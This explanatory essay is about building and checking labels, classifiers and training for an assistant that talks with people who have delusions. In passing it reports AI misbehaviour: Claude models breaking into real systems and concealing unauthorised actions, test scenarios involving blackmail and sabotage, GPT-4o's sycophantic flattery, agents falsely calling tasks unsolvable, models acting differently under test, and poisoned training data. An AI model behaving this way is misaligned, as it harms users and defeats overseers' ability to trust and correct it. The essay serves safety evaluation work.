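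The argument starts from tasks that have no clear test of success and that people judge with systematic errors, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a larger one. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice. Suppose an agent makes 50 mistakes that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 50 that they catch 10% of the time. If training removes everything they catch, 5 of the first kind and 45 of the second remain. The total has halved, but 90% of the remaining mistakes are of the kind that reviewers usually miss.

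Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect hidden mistakes. Agents may make errors unlike any that people make, use arguments that people can't follow, or produce more work than reviewers can check properly. Copies of one model also share its weaknesses. If ten of their papers each seem to show that a system is safe, but all rely on the same false assumption, together they may provide little more evidence than one. In many fields later experiments would expose the error, but in AI safety research developers might discover it only after releasing a dangerous system.

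Decomposition and debate only partly address this. Some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgement, and somebody has to combine answers that may be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues think that decomposition remains useful if each smaller question is easier to judge than the original, but they regard how often that is true as an open question. They offer an argument without an experiment, so they can't show how quickly mistakes would concentrate or how well reviewers would adapt.

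The same could happen with the psychiatrist's summaries. If doctors reliably notice wrong doses but miss dangerous combinations of drugs, training on their labels will fix the dose errors but not the dangerous combinations. A critic built from the same model as the summarising tool may well miss those combinations too, so the company should also try a critic from a different developer.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team hides errors in a body of research and another team looks for them with AI help. The company could adapt this to patient records by removing drug reactions, kidney results and other important facts from good summaries and asking doctors to find what is missing. It should separately count the omissions doctors find unaided, those they find with a critic, and those they miss even with the critic. These last omissions show where a specialist needs to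 read the original record, even if the summary and critique look clean.

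## Using labels together with written rules

A written rule leaves out part of the clinicians' standard, and many different rules fit the same labels, so the company can use each to compensate for the other. It can start by drafting a rule from the labels.

### Drafting a rule from ten replies

Suppose the clinicians have labelled ten replies to the user who believes the neighbours are sending messages through the radiators:

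| Bad | Acceptable |
|---|---|
| Suggests keeping a log of the messages | Says that the nights sound exhausting |
| Recommends a firm that looks for listening devices | Asks how the user has been sleeping |
| Suggests telling a psychiatrist so that an official record exists | Suggests ringing a crisis line if the fear gets worse |
| Remarks that the messages match the neighbours' working hours | Asks who else knows how hard the nights are |
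| Suggests recording the radiators overnight | Says that it cannot hear the messages but that they sound frightening |

A language model reads the ten labelled replies and proposes rules, including the two that fitted the first four labels. The instruction rule (a reply is bad if it tells the user to do something) gives the wrong label for the crisis line and the remark about working hours, so it fits only eight of the ten. The evidence rule (a reply is bad if it seeks or supplies evidence for the belief) fits all ten.

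A perfect score on ten replies is weak evidence that a rule is right. A rule that is right on 75% of replies has a 5.6% chance of fitting all ten (0.75¹⁰). If the model proposes 20 such rules and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one fits all ten is about 69%. The company therefore has to test the draft on replies the model hasn't seen.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) automates this kind of drafting for comparisons between replies. It looks for a "constitution", a short list of principles in ordinary language, that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original human choices as possible. A model first proposes principles that would explain why someone preferred one reply to another. A program then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests those against the comparisons and discards the ones that do badly. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*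 (2025) objects that each principle comes from a single pair of replies, so weak principles can displace better ones before the final list is chosen.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tried to fix this. Their version drops weak principles early and rewrites doubtful ones, using cases where those principles succeeded and cases where they failed. Across three public datasets and six language models, models following the principles matched people's choices on 65.5% of new comparisons, up from 64.5%. The increase is within the margin of error, and guessing would score 50%.

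The experiment also shows why principles should be tested on new cases. Using a majority vote across principles, the original set matched people's judgments on 69.5% of the comparisons used to select it but on only 60.7% of new ones. The rewritten principles did better on new comparisons, at 64.6%.

A list of principles also leaves open what to do when they conflict. With the original principles, a language model that read the whole list agreed with the majority vote on only 73% of comparisons. Rewriting raised this to 78%. A model that reads the list has to decide for itself which principle matters most, so some of its accuracy comes from its own standard. (The company's test of its written rule needed a control for the same reason.)

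Writing out how the principles combine can be harder than writing the principles. "Go with the majority" is a short instruction, but Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree needs at least 2^((d - 1)/2) end points to count the votes of d principles exactly. For 29 principles, that is 16,384. A tree that follows the first applicable principle in a fixed order needs only 59. People who write if-then rules may therefore write a priority list even when they judge by adding up many weak signs. This could partly explain why a weighted sum predicted the business students' grades better than their own rules did.

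### Two replies that break the rule

The company now tests the evidence rule on new replies, and for two of them the result differs from the clinicians' judgement. In the first, the user writes that a psychiatrist has asked for a record of when the messages come, to see whether a new medicine is working, and the assistant sets out a diary. This reply breaks the rule, but the clinicians accept it. In the second, the assistant offers to draft a polite letter asking the neighbours to stop. The letter collects no evidence, so the reply passes, but the clinicians mark it as bad because it treats the messages as real.

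The obvious changes to the rule would cause new mistakes. If the company added "unless a psychiatrist has asked for it", any user could get a log by mentioning a psychiatrist. If it added "or if it treats the belief as true", the rule might reject a suggestion to put on music when the messages start, which the clinicians accept as a way of coping. The company therefore leaves the rule unchanged and stores both replies as labelled exceptions, each with the whole conversation, the verdict and the words that the clinicians underlined. Once it has twenty exceptions like the diary, someone can try again to put the exception into words.

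Some researchers simplify rules by ignoring exceptions. When Ng and colleagues prepared safety regulations for people and models to apply to photographs, they removed clauses containing words such as "except" or "unless". This made each rule clearer, but a scene that the full regulation permits could then count as a violation.

Writing an exception into a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will understand it. In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke the content policies of platforms such as YouTube and Reddit into 93 small rules and identified 92 relations between them. One rule may override another, as when a policy bans depictions of sexual violence but allows them when they are meant to raise awareness. A rule may also be a precondition for another, change its threshold or have no effect on it. The researchers gave ten models the policy text and the separate rules, and asked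 how the rules were related. The best model scored 64.8 out of 100 on macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each type of relation and averages the results across types.

The models also had trouble recognising when they lacked the information to decide. The best scored 64.5 at judging whether the evidence given was enough to settle a case. In the diary case it isn't enough, because the right verdict depends on whether a psychiatrist really asked for the diary.

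### Using decided cases as precedents

The company can use its stored exceptions roughly as a court uses precedents:

1. For each new reply, a program finds the most similar decided cases.
2. A judge, here a language model, reads those cases along with the rule and the new conversation.
3. The judge follows the rule unless a closely similar case went the other way.
4. If the closest cases conflict, or the rule seems not to fit and no case is close, the reply goes to a clinician, whose verdict joins the list.

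Precedents can record verdicts that nobody can explain, but a verdict alone doesn't show which feature decided the case. Suppose the assistant offers to draft a letter apologising to the neighbours for shouting at them last night. It closely resembles the rejected letter, so a judge that compared wording would probably reject it too. A clinician might well accept it, because an apology doesn't require the messages to be real. The underlined words help to tell the two letters apart. A short note would also help, but it would be another partial rule.

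The choice of precedents can also matter a great deal. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) gave four language models conditions taken from written rules and asked whether a fixed check could settle each one or whether it needed judgement. The models often disagreed on regulatory text. Rhodes then gave them more detailed instructions with eight worked examples, in effect a short list of precedents. The models now agreed on 71 conditions they had previously disagreed on, but their shared answer was right for only 58% of these.

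When Rhodes replaced the eight examples with eight others that were equally correct, the newly agreed answers were right 76% of the time. Only 63% of the conditions settled with either set were settled with both. Because judges that have read the same precedents can agree on a wrong answer, the company should try several selections of precedents and compare the results on labelled replies that appear in none of them.

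### Deciding what a program can check

Rhodes's main question matters to anyone who mixes rules with judgement, because either a program or a judge has to check each condition in a rule. A program can check whether a reply gives the crisis line's current number, but not whether this was the right moment to offer it. If the company leaves that second kind of condition to a program, the program will approve replies that nobody has really assessed. Having a judge check what a program could check wastes some time and money.

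Rhodes tested whether language models could do the sorting, using Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on 832 conditions. On clear cases, the models agreed almost perfectly (0.92 to 0.99 on Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected scale like Krippendorff's alpha). On 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and guidance from FINRA, an American financial regulator, agreement between pairs of models fell to between 0.20 and 0.50.

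On regulatory text, the models erred in opposite directions. GPT-4o called only 1% of the conditions that needed judgement checkable, while Llama called 37% of them checkable. Trusting only unanimous answers therefore worked well, and 97% of the conditions that all the models called checkable really were. On the rules of a working AI agent that handles credit, all four models often made the riskier mistake of calling a condition checkable when it needed judgement. They did so for between 29% and 71% of such conditions, and GPT-4o was the worst. Unanimous answers were therefore less reliable on these rules. Of the conditions that all four models called checkable, 83% really were, compared with 67% of all the conditions.

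These figures have several weaknesses. Only 24 of the agent's conditions needed judgement, and a language model supplied the reference answers for the regulatory text. When a person supplied the answers instead, for 53 FINRA rules, the four models again disagreed with one another, but this time all of them tended to call rules a matter of judgement. The models are also old for late 2026, and stronger ones may do better. A small reasoning model that Rhodes added did worse, wrongly calling 92% of the agent's judgement conditions checkable.

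Rhodes suggests that the agent's rules misled the models because the rules look mechanical. One rule forbade the agent from setting a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. The field is easy to check, but the agent fills it in itself, so the check would only show what the agent recorded.

The company could make the same mistake with the diary by adding a field for "psychiatrist has asked for a record" and having a program check it. The check is worthless if the assistant fills in the field from what users tell it, but safe if the psychiatrist's clinic fills it in.

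Rhodes suggests building and testing each proposed check. The check must read only data that the agent can't write, change its result when someone changes those data, and give the same result when the record is reworded. This test accepted 20 conditions from the agent's rules and was right about 17 (85%), little better than asking for a unanimous answer. The company has few enough rules for its clinicians and engineers to sort the conditions themselves before the assistant goes into use.

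### Rubrics scored by a model

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for judging a reply. The clinicians write the criteria and give each a weight, and a language model decides whether a reply meets each one. A program then combines the answers into a *rubric reward*, which can train the assistant:

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

Suppose the rubric gives 3 points for acknowledging distress, 4 for not affirming the belief, 3 for offering a practical next step and 5 for not helping to build up evidence. The reply suggesting a log meets the first three criteria and scores 10/15, or 0.67. A curt reply that does no harm but offers neither sympathy nor a next step scores 9/15, or 0.60, so training on this rubric would favour the reply suggesting a log.

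Weighting the criteria lets a strength on one make up for a failure on another, but the clinicians don't believe other strengths can make up for a failure on evidence. They could instead give a zero to any reply that fails the last criterion. The rubric would still omit whatever they cannot put into words, and training may make replies worse in those respects while improving them on the written criteria.

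The rubric's effect also depends on which model applies it. Clifford and colleagues gave different models the same principle and the same pair of replies. Even when two models agreed that the principle applied, they picked the same reply only about 73% of the time. A single model asked twice picked the same reply about 81% of the time. Replacing the grading model could therefore change the standard without anyone editing the rubric. Before switching, the company should run the new grader on replies the clinicians have already labelled and check which verdicts change.

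### Written principles that produce the labels

In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method called *constitutional AI*. People wrote a list of principles. A model answered harmful requests, criticised its own answers using a principle from the list, and rewrote them. The developers trained the model on the rewritten answers. A model then used the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and the developers trained a reward model on those choices. People still labelled answers for helpfulness, but the AI labelled them for harmlessness.

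Having a model label replies using written principles removes the shortage of labels, but no expert judges the individual cases. Where the wording is ambiguous, the model decides by its own standard and may repeat that decision thousands of times. If the principle were "never affirm a belief that has no basis in reality", a model that took it literally would label every reply suggesting a log as acceptable. The company could reduce this risk by having clinicians label a few hundred of the same replies and revising the principles wherever the two sets of labels differ.

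More recent work uses written principles to improve the examples a model learns from. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had Claude answer people asking for advice about ethical dilemmas. Claude then reviewed each conversation against the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why, and rewrote the answer to fit.

The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on these answers, then tested it on fictional scenarios in which it faced a dilemma itself and could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved about 1% of the time. When they left out the final rewriting step, it misbehaved 19% of the time, only slightly less than the 22% before any of this training.

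### Whether principles carry further than examples

Kutasov and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach of training on dilemmas like those in the test. The amount of training text is measured here in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
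| The same kind of dilemma, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| More dilemmas with reasoning | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, even though every example showed the assistant resisting a temptation much like those in the test. To get examples with more reasoning, the researchers gave Claude instructions about values such as honesty and openness while it wrote them, then removed the instructions before training. Other examples showed Claude giving advice, and these were far less like the test because a person faced the dilemma rather than Claude. They still worked as well as 28 times as much test-like data.

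The difference was larger in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits. The model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure. Training on cases like the test can therefore make a problem harder to detect, because it improves the test score without improving behaviour elsewhere.

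In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. This cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written to target blackmail. In related experiments, the benefit of training on such documents persisted through further reinforcement learning.

Written principles may help by influencing which of many possible rules a model learns from its examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents discussing a written specification before the usual training on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values if their earlier documents discussed different specifications.

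The company could try this with its ten replies. It would first train one copy of the assistant on documents explaining why building up evidence can strengthen a delusion, then train that copy and a second copy that hasn't seen them on the same labels. If the documents work, the first copy should be more likely than the second to suggest the crisis line and less likely to remark on the neighbours' working hours.

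None of this shows that principles can replace labels for a tacit rule. The reasons in Kutasov and colleagues' examples came from Claude and from values that people had already written down. The clinicians may not have reached their verdicts for the reasons they gave, and training on a plausible but mistaken reason might spread the mistake just as widely. The advice also differed from the test-like dilemmas in format and in how Claude prepared it, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of stating reasons. Anthropic did all of this work on its own models, mostly small and mid-sized ones, and the researchers acknowledge the methods may work less well on more capable models.

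A later assessment from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) stated in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions.

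Both accounts can be true, because training on principles can generalise further than training on examples but still not far enough. Kutasov and colleagues compared methods on particular tests and audits, whereas Lindsey describes how such training tends to go. The company should expect principles to help but not rely on them in situations it hasn't tested. It could train the assistant on written principles together with labelled replies about delusions of persecution, then have clinicians judge its replies to users who believe they have a divine mission. If those replies are no better than before, the principles have not generalised, and the company needs labels for that kind of delusion as well.

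## Checking the labels and the trained model

Someone at the company who did not help build the labels, the classifier or the retrained assistant should decide whether to accept them. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that people who evaluate their own document search have an incentive to check fewer of the documents it left out, because a small sample is less likely to contain one it should have found. The assessor should also fix the sample sizes and pass marks before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

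### Five checks in order

The checks start with the labels, because the clinicians' verdicts decide the result of every later check.

| Check | What the clinicians judge | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Blind repeats | 200 replies they have already labelled, about half of them as bad | They change many verdicts |
| 2. Reference set | 300 replies, with the full record and no time limit | The original labels or the classifier are often wrong on one kind of reply |
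| 3. Flagged and unflagged replies | Random samples of both | The classifier may be missing more bad replies than the company can accept |
| 4. Search for missed kinds | Replies that people elicit for each kind of delusion | The classifier passes a kind of bad reply that has few or no labels |
| 5. Fresh outputs | New replies from the final version of the assistant | Bad replies are as common as before, or bad in a new way |

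The repeats need to include many replies first labelled bad, because a clinician who marked everything acceptable would also repeat all her verdicts. In the test of the written rule, where about half the replies were bad, the clinicians repeated 92% of their verdicts. With another 200 replies of that kind, a result below about 86% would be hard to attribute to chance, and the company should find out why before continuing.

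The engineers must not train on the reference set or use it to adjust the classifier, or it will stop being a test. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) advises choosing a reference set that covers every category and includes cases near the threshold, and lists the right size for such a set as an open question. The people who label the reference set should not see the classifier's verdicts. If a language model does the classifying, the company should repeat the check whenever it changes that model.

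A high score on the reference set shows only that the classifier matches the labels. In Dubois and colleagues' example, a language model looked for AI agents that refused to do their tasks. Its combined score for precision and recall was 0.998 out of 1 on 400 samples. While reviewing the results, the researchers noticed that some agents had given up and claimed the task was unsolvable, so they had to widen their definition of refusal to include these cases. The assessor should therefore read some of the replies as well as the scores.

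### What a clean sample rules out

If a share p of replies is bad, the chance that n random replies include no bad ones is (1 - p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 - p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. If the true rate were above 3/n, a sample of n with no cases would occur less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper limit on the rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the rule when some were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

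| Rate to rule out | Clean replies needed | Reading time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 hours |

An assistant that meets the target can still fail the test. If its true rate were 1 in 200,000, half the rate in the last row, a sample of 300,000 replies would have only a 22% chance of containing no bad ones. Even at 1 in 1,000,000, the chance would be only 74%.

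Small samples work well for common events. Chae and colleagues had experts label 677 case notes and estimated that between 3.5% and 6.0% of notes recorded major milestones.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how far a clean result, meaning one with no failures, should change an assessor's mind. If the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean test of 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Even one failure in the 520 would favour the lower rate, because a 1% rate would usually produce about five. But if the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean test shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3, and one failure would favour the higher rate.

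The rule of three also assumes that the cases are independent. If the clinicians read ten replies from each of 500 conversations, the replies in one conversation will tend to be good or bad together. As Kaur explains, the usual approximate correction divides the number of cases by

1 + (m - 1)ρ

where m is the number of replies in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 5,000 replies are worth only about 2,600 independent ones. Choosing replies at random from the whole month's traffic avoids most of this loss.

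### How many bad replies the classifier missed

Suppose the classifier flags 20,000 of the month's 1,000,000 replies. The clinicians check 1,000 of the flagged replies, chosen at random, and find that 45 are bad. That implies about 900 bad replies among all the flagged ones:

20,000 × 45/1,000 = 900

They also check 5,000 of the 980,000 unflagged replies and find no bad ones. By the rule of three, up to 3 in 5,000 of the unflagged replies could still be bad, which allows about 588 misses:

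980,000 × 3/5,000 = 588

The classifier may therefore catch as little as 900/(900 + 588), or about 60%, of the bad replies.

In legal document review, *elusion* is the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant, according to *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021). Here the upper limit on elusion is 0.06%, so the company could truthfully report that at least 99.94% of unflagged replies are acceptable, even if 40% of all bad replies went unflagged.

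The best single estimate is no safer. With no bad replies in the unflagged sample, it puts the number of misses at zero and the share caught at 100%. A single bad reply in the sample would change the picture considerably:

| Bad replies among 5,000 unflagged | Best estimate of misses | 95% upper limit on misses | Share caught, best estimate | Share caught at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 588 | 100% | 60% |
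| 1 | 196 | 930 | 82% | 49% |
| 2 | 392 | 1,234 | 70% | 42% |

Webber gives an example of how misleading the best estimate can be. A search returns 2,000 documents, 1,000 of them relevant, and leaves out 100,000, 3,000 of them relevant, so it has found 25% of the relevant documents. If someone checks 100 documents from each pile, the estimate of that share averages 31%. About one time in twenty, the sample of left-out documents contains nothing relevant, and the estimate is 100%.

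The upper limit isn't a forecast either, because the true number of misses can be much lower. Drug regulators have companies use the rule of three for side effects that nobody saw in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. If the assistant sends 1,000 bad replies a month, the classifier missed only about 100, and a sample of 5,000 would contain none of them 60% of the time. A clean sample therefore can't distinguish 100 misses from 500 very well.

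To show that the classifier catches at least 90%, the company would have to lower the upper limit to 100 misses. That takes 29,400 clean replies and about 980 hours of reading. If there were 100 misses, a sample of that size would contain about three of them, so the classifier would have to be considerably better than 90% to have a good chance of passing.

The 900 is also an estimate. Finding 45 bad replies in a sample of 1,000 is compatible with a true total of about 660 to 1,200. If it were 660 and there were 588 misses, the classifier would catch only 53% of bad replies, although both samples would have to be unrepresentative by chance for this to happen.

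Labelling mistakes widen the range further. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine medical studies, recommends asking how thorough a study's detection methods were whenever it reports no harm. If the clinicians overlooked the same share of bad replies in both samples, the totals would be too low, but the estimated share that the classifier catches would not change. However, they are likely to overlook a larger share in the unflagged sample, where bad replies are much rarer and probably subtler. Suppose they notice 80% of the bad replies in the flagged sample but only half of those in the unflagged one, and never label a good reply as bad. The classifier would then have caught about 1,125 bad replies and could have missed 1,176, so it might catch as little as 49%. The company can also estimate what share the clinicians notice by using the known bad replies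 it mixes in to keep them alert.

The company could find more misses by reading more of the unflagged replies with high scores, where misses are probably more common, but this is a poor way to rule misses out. If the clinicians spent 1,000 of their 5,000 readings on the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged replies, they would have 4,000 left for the other 930,000. Even if none of those 4,000 were bad, there could be about 700 misses among the low-scoring replies alone.

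A quicker test is to run the classifier on 200 known bad replies. If it catches 180, it probably catches between 85% and 94% of bad replies like those. But bad replies the company has never found may be harder to catch. The assessor should therefore report that the classifier catches about 90% of bad replies of the kinds the company knows about, and at least about 60% of all bad replies.

The flagged sample also shows how many acceptable replies the classifier blocks. If 900 of the 20,000 flagged replies are bad, the other 19,100 are acceptable, so the classifier blocks about 21 acceptable replies for each bad one it catches. Blocking is then worthwhile only if a missed bad reply does more than about 21 times as much harm as a blocked acceptable one.

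### Searching for missed kinds

Random samples rarely include the rarest faults, so the assessor also needs people to try to draw out each kind of bad reply. If the classifier passes a bad reply, the company should label more replies of that kind, retrain the classifier, and repeat the checks on new samples, because rerunning the old test would show only whether the failures already found had been fixed.

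A search can also fail because it leaves out relevant data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. The company had an AI agent look for tests in which Claude could have had internet access, scanned about 141,000 transcripts, and reported three incidents in July. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator, it found that the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. One of those transcripts contained a fourth incident.

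Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring but limited evidence that the search was thorough, since a scan that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. The people who designed the second scan also knew about all four.

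The assessor can look for similar gaps by asking which replies and actions could never have entered the samples. These might include replies in other languages, replies sent while the logging system was down, and actions outside the chat, such as setting reminders.

### Labelling what the final assistant writes

If the company has used the labels to train the assistant, it needs fresh labels on the new version's replies. The clinicians should judge a random sample of these replies and, separately, the ones the reward model scores highest, since training favours mistakes that score well. Before release, the engineers can collect replies by giving the new version messages from past conversations. This doesn't show how users would have responded to the new replies, so the company should repeat the check during a limited release.

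One reply to each message gives a fair estimate of the overall failure rate, but it can make a dangerous message look safe. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) gave models the same prompts 100 times each. About 5.5% of the answers were failures even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model's answers least random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), some queries produced a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. For the riskiest messages, such as one from a user about to stop eating, the company should therefore generate many replies, run the classifier on all of them, and have the clinicians read the worst-scoring ones.

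*Estimating Tail Risks* also proposes a cheaper way to estimate rare failures, called *importance sampling*. It collects replies from another model that misbehaves more often, then gives each reply the weight

(assistant's probability of the reply) / (other model's probability of the reply)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies from the other model are bad, and the assistant is 1/500 as likely as that model to give each bad reply. The assistant's estimated failure rate is then 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. The estimate will be too low if the assistant has a fault that the other model never shows.

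Showing that the new version is better than the old one can take even more labels than setting a limit on its failures. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,700 prompts per version, and detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 37,000. Comparing the versions on difficult messages that often produce bad replies is usually more practical, but an improvement there may not carry over to ordinary traffic.

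The assessor should also ask what the results count. In Kaur's example, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts to its Claude 2 model had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But the company had generated five responses to each prompt, and it didn't report how many of all 1,640 were harmful. Users would care about that number because they receive individual responses.

### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

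On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. An assistant for people with delusions could do a great deal of harm by behaving this way.

OpenAI had made several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

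Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. However, some experienced staff who had spent time talking to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, even though the company had been discussing the risk for a while.

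OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions and released the update. By Sunday, two days after completing the release, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI later described the release as "the wrong call" and committed to blocking releases over problems it couldn't measure precisely, even when user tests looked good. Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the tests and user trials over the testers.

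### Weighing an objection that nobody can explain

Suppose the company's new assistant passes all five checks, but one clinician says something is wrong with its replies and can't say what. The company has already trained a classifier on thousands of verdicts that the clinicians couldn't fully explain, so it would be inconsistent to ignore this one because she can't explain it. Pressing her for a reason may only lead her to invent one.

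The ChatGPT episode doesn't show how often such objections are right, because OpenAI describes one release that went badly and leaves out any that testers doubted but that turned out well. Testers may also object simply because a new version is unfamiliar.

The company can estimate the value of an objection from its own records. Kaur gives the usual rule for a release decision, which is to go ahead only if the odds that the system is unsafe are below

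(harm of an unnecessary delay) / (harm of releasing an unsafe system)

Suppose an update that passes the tests has odds of 1 to 20 of having a serious fault, and releasing a faulty update does ten times as much harm as a week's delay. The company should delay if the odds are above 1 to 10, so without an objection it would release the update. If clinicians object to 60% of faulty updates and 20% of good ones, an objection triples the odds to 3 to 20, and the company should delay. If they instead object to 50% of good updates, an objection raises the odds only to 1.2 to 20, and the company should release the update.

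A test result should count against the objection only if the test could have detected the fault. OpenAI's tests didn't measure sycophancy, so passing them was weak evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic. Users' approval was probably misleading on this point, because people may well prefer a sycophantic model.

An objection should usually delay a release long enough for someone to investigate. The company could give other clinicians 100 pairs of replies, one from each version, without saying which is which, and ask which reply in each pair is worse. If they choose the new version's reply at least 65 times, the objection probably has some basis, since guessing would produce this result less than 1 time in 500. The clinician who objected should help choose the conversations, because the fault may appear only in some of them or only after several days.

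If the comparison finds nothing, the company's clinical lead should decide whether to release the change, and record both the decision and the objection. For a small change to the assistant's wording, the lead might reasonably go ahead with a limited release. If the clinician thinks users could be seriously harmed and the company can easily keep the old version running, waiting longer has little downside. Recording what happens after each objection will give the company better figures for the next decision.

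### Claims that these checks cannot support

No number of clean samples can show that the assistant never feeds a delusion, or that it is unable to. But as Kaur points out, one failure that testers can reproduce proves that a model is capable of the behaviour.

The upper limit also applies only to the kind of traffic the company sampled. Kaur notes that if harm occurs only on messages that are almost absent from a test but common in real use, the test can show no failures while the real failure rate is close to 100%. A limit measured in March may not hold in April if a new group of users arrives or the company changes the assistant.

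The company also cannot multiply the miss rates of separate safeguards to estimate how often they all fail, because two classifiers, like two clinicians, may miss the same replies. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that testing a system's parts separately gains nothing over testing the whole when their failures may be related in any way. The company should therefore test the assistant and all its filters together.

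Approving each training example separately doesn't show that the whole set is safe to train on. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed with small models that the same examples can have little effect in one training set and a harmful effect in another. The company therefore has to check the trained model as well as the labels.

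Pre-release checks are also weak evidence about an assistant that behaves differently when it detects a test, or that meets situations the tests didn't include. After the break-ins by its Claude models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for that behaviour, but says the most concerning behaviour is still difficult to find before release.

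These checks compare the assistant with the clinicians' judgement, so they can't show that the judgement is right. If every clinician believed that asking about the timing of the messages was harmless, the assistant could pass every check while its questions kept users awake. The company would discover this only by finding out what happened to the users.
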